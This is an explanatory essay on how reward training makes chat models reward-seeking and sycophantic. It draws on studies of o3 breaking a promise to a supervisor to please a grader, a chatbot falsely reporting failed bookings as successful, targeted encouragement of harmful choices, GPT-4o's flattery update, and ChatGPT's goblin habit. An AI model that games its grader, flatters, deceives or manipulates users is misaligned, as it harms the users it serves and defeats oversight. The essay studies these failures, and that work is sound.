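A policy can learn to write whatever scores well without representing where the score comes from. More capable models may also learn to work out what earns reward from their grader, which can be any process that scores their output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as behavior that depends on the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards.

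Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult software tests is hacking the reward, even if it never reasons about a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. During that time, it can write the same text as a model that does what its developers want. The two models then earn the same reward and incur the same KL penalty, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

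The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that described the grader as rewarding one thing and users or developers as wanting the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then follows the grader, the model is reward-seeking. They didn't use the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognized such a prompt as a test.

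They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 24% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

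The pattern also appeared on average across 14 sets of tasks involving harmless coding style choices, though its strength varied between sets. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the model became more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority it had read about.

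*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives an example from a late version of the model. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4".

The researchers also tested their method on models that others had deliberately trained to hack rewards. The average gap on a coding-style choice was 86 points for one based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

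OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments measured what a policy wrote and how it scored under one reward at a time. They didn't vary what the policy had read about that reward. The repeated "easily easily easily!" shows that training led the model to write text that exploited a weakness in the classifier, but there's no sign that the model had any concept of a classifier to please.

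## Style rewards and user approval in deployed chat models

Companies that sell chatbots also reward their models for a pleasing style and for user approval. OpenAI has described two cases in which such rewards changed ChatGPT in ways it hadn't intended. An update in April 2025 led the chatbot to flatter people. A year later, the company traced the chatbot's growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for sounding nerdy.

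### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained each update in two stages. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then was trained by reinforcement learning with several rewards for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The weight of each reward affected how the model behaved.

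The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users when they need correction or frank advice.

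OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that seem harmless alone can add up. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and a new reward and another change each favor the flattering answer by 0.3. Tested alone, either change leaves the frank answer 0.2 ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about how developers train language models, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was easy to overoptimize. He argues that when training combines several rewards, the policy improves on whichever reward is simplest. OpenAI has not confirmed Lambert's account, and calls its own explanation an early assessment.

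The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect. Later research found a general effect under test conditions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) put a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Without further training, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

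#### What the tests missed

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts chat with the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it.

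OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the New York Times learned that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The experts were a more independent check than the A/B test, which had much the same weakness as the 2019 evaluation in which one pool of labellers supplied the training data and judged the result. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained partly on those ratings could do well because of the behavior that testers needed to catch.

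The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavior or personality problems, even when the metrics looked good. It did not say that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

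### Training on hearts at Meta

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't isolate the effect of the thumbs reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment that Meta ran on its own chatbot. Users could press and hold a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted Love reactions. A KL penalty limited drift from the starting model.

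Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well established, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The 9.7% increase has a similar margin, so the true figure could be between about 1% and 19%.

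The models trained for hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues confirmed the change in tone with a sentiment classifier, the kind of network that supplied the reward in 2019. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The goodbyes came from a correlation in the data. People often add a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The model trained with the largest weight on hearts began to end conversations that users hadn't finished. It said goodbye to one user each of the several times they typed gibberish.

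A KL penalty could hardly have stopped the model from saying "bye" more often. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence if nothing else changes. Han and colleagues controlled the behavior by reducing the weight on hearts. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Training on its scores then produced more hearts. The problems arose mostly because an answer could earn a heart without being useful.

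### Targeting the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could change a chatbot's behavior. They used simulated users, partly because exposing real people to the resulting chatbot would be unethical. A second language model played the users and rated the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

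In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them because they approved of replies that did.

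The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

Common remedies had limited success. Filling up to 75% of the training data with safety examples did little to stop the harmful replies, though it improved scores on the standard tests. In the booking task, when the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

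Real users are more varied than these simulated ones, whose ratings the researchers designed to be exploitable. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such ratings, but not how often real people give them. It also points to a difference between users and hired labellers, which is that a user's messages give clues about what that person will approve of, while a model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge it. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a coauthor of the paper on overoptimization with gold reward models, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

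### Do people prefer flattery?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. This suggested that models learn to agree with users from ordinary preference data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked whether the agreement in such preference data was inappropriate. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

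The datasets differed on cases where the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favor of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. This suggests that the choice of raters and instructions can greatly reduce the problem. But the researchers did not train a model on these preferences, so they couldn't see what effect even a small gap would have.

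*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when training makes a model more likely to agree with a false claim, assuming training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty. Agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(r / β) is higher for answers that agree than for answers that don't, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, agreement increases when the answers that agree have the higher average reward.

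Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correction. The best policy agrees 29% of the time at a β of 1 and 65% of the time at a β of 0.25. The larger shift requires only about 0.5 nats of KL divergence. The penalty makes the shift smaller but doesn't change its direction. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the policy at a β of 0.25 would agree about 7% of the time, so a model that starts out confident in the facts is less at risk.

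Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to keep those answers from becoming more common, which in this example means 0.5 points. They prove that, of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy stays closest to the one ordinary training would produce. A developer would still need a reliable way to identify such answers.

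### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't find the cause until the habit got much worse with GPT-5.4.

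ChatGPT then let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

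The instructions could explain only part of this. OpenAI compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher.

#### How the habit spread

OpenAI gave this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. When it tracked the habit during training, however, it found that mentions without the Nerdy instructions started lower but grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them.

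The company also reused model outputs as examples for supervised training. Some of these contained goblins, so later models learned the habit by imitation and produced more examples of it. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. People noticed this instruction before OpenAI published its explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after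 OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to reproduce the spread in small open models using supervised training on answers that mentioned goblins, with no reinforcement learning. When they gave the model character instructions during this training, such as to act as a competitive person, it mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under those instructions but only 0.4% under others. But if the model had first learned to mention goblins with no special instructions, training under a character raised the rate under other instructions from 46.4% to 68.0%.

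This supports part of OpenAI's explanation. Once reused outputs had made goblins part of the model's ordinary behavior, further training under one personality could have increased them everywhere. But it doesn't explain why the habit spread during the Nerdy training, which used reinforcement learning on a much larger model.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty could limit the habit's spread. They trained a model on goblin answers under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", which normally makes the habit spread to other instructions. They added a penalty for changing what the model wrote when it had no instructions. Goblin mentions under other instructions fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training instruction rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. An ordinary KL penalty might not prevent this spread, just as it apparently did not prevent InstructGPT's losses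 in translation.

In a separate coding experiment with reinforcement learning, this penalty and an ordinary KL penalty both nearly eliminated reward hacking. Under the training instructions, accuracy was 44.2% with the new penalty and 40.7% with the ordinary one, compared with 38.0% before training. But results varied by several points between runs, so the new penalty's advantage is uncertain.

#### Rewards that bring other traits along

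The Nerdy reward favored goblins although it was meant to encourage a playful style. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately produced a similar side effect. They asked a language model to write scoring instructions for 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the model wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

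The researchers then trained some copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that followed these instructions and, for comparison, other copies with a judge that rewarded the opposite of each value. The models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and the comparison models did so 36.9% of the time. The difference was small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily during training. The researchers had chosen values likely to show the effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

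### How these cases compare with the GPT-2 experiments

The text GPT-2 produced when trained without a KL penalty was obviously broken. ChatGPT's flattery and mentions of goblins were fluent, and a single example might even have suited the conversation. They are more like the output of the cheerful chatbots of 2019 and the model that supposedly turned every story into a wedding party.

The chat models' rewards were also partly right. A thumbs-up often marks a good answer, and a goblin metaphor is a fair example of nerdy playfulness, whereas the sentiment classifier was plainly wrong about "easily easily easily". The goblins, like the weddings, were a problem mainly because they were repetitive. The flattery is closer to the copied summaries of 2019, where labellers' choices differed from what the researchers wanted.

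The change could be slight in any one conversation. Meta's most heavily trained model received only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and OpenAI described a single "little goblin" as possibly charming. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so a bad answer to one user in a thousand would have reached half a million people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count isn't limited to the April update, and it doesn't establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused.

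Average scores gave little warning in any of these cases. GPT-2's reward curve looked excellent, but reading a few samples was enough to see that the output was gibberish. GPT-4o's testers read its answers, and some sensed that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. In the goblin case, no test score fell and no training measurement spiked, and users and employees noticed the word because they kept seeing it.

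### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI doesn't mention a KL penalty in either of its explanations, so it is unclear whether these runs had one, how strong any penalty was, or which model served as the reference. The two episodes therefore aren't evidence that a KL penalty failed or that leaving one out caused the problem. Of the three products, only Meta's chatbot is known to have had a penalty during this training, and Han and colleagues don't report its strength or the resulting divergence.

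OpenAI also hasn't published how it weighted its rewards or how much more sycophantic the April update was than the version before it. It hasn't said whether the Nerdy reward came from people's choices or from a model following written instructions. People may simply have liked the goblins, or the wording of the instructions may have accidentally led a model to favor them.

### Ordinary errors or a lasting weakness?

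Some of the evidence suggests that these were ordinary mistakes in reward design. Lambert calls the GPT-4o update "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error" and rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward and removed it. At Meta, a smaller weight on hearts avoided the repeated goodbyes. In the Community Alignment data, people don't always reward unwarranted agreement.

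But Lambert also expects that developers will never fully solve the problems of training on human feedback. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy and considered it a problem for the whole industry. It persisted in 2026, when Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, quoted an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users may especially want agreement on these topics, and it's hard to check whether they should get it.

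The goblins fit the first explanation better. Nobody wanted them, and a developer who knows about such a habit can search for the word and remove the reward. Sycophancy is harder to remove because approval is part of what makes an assistant good. Users approve of correct and kind answers as well as flattering ones, so a developer who discards the signal loses useful information.

Long-term measures may not solve this either. Han and colleagues suggest trying retention (how many users come back) as a reward. They had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. But according to the New York Times, users also kept coming back to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was one reason OpenAI released it.
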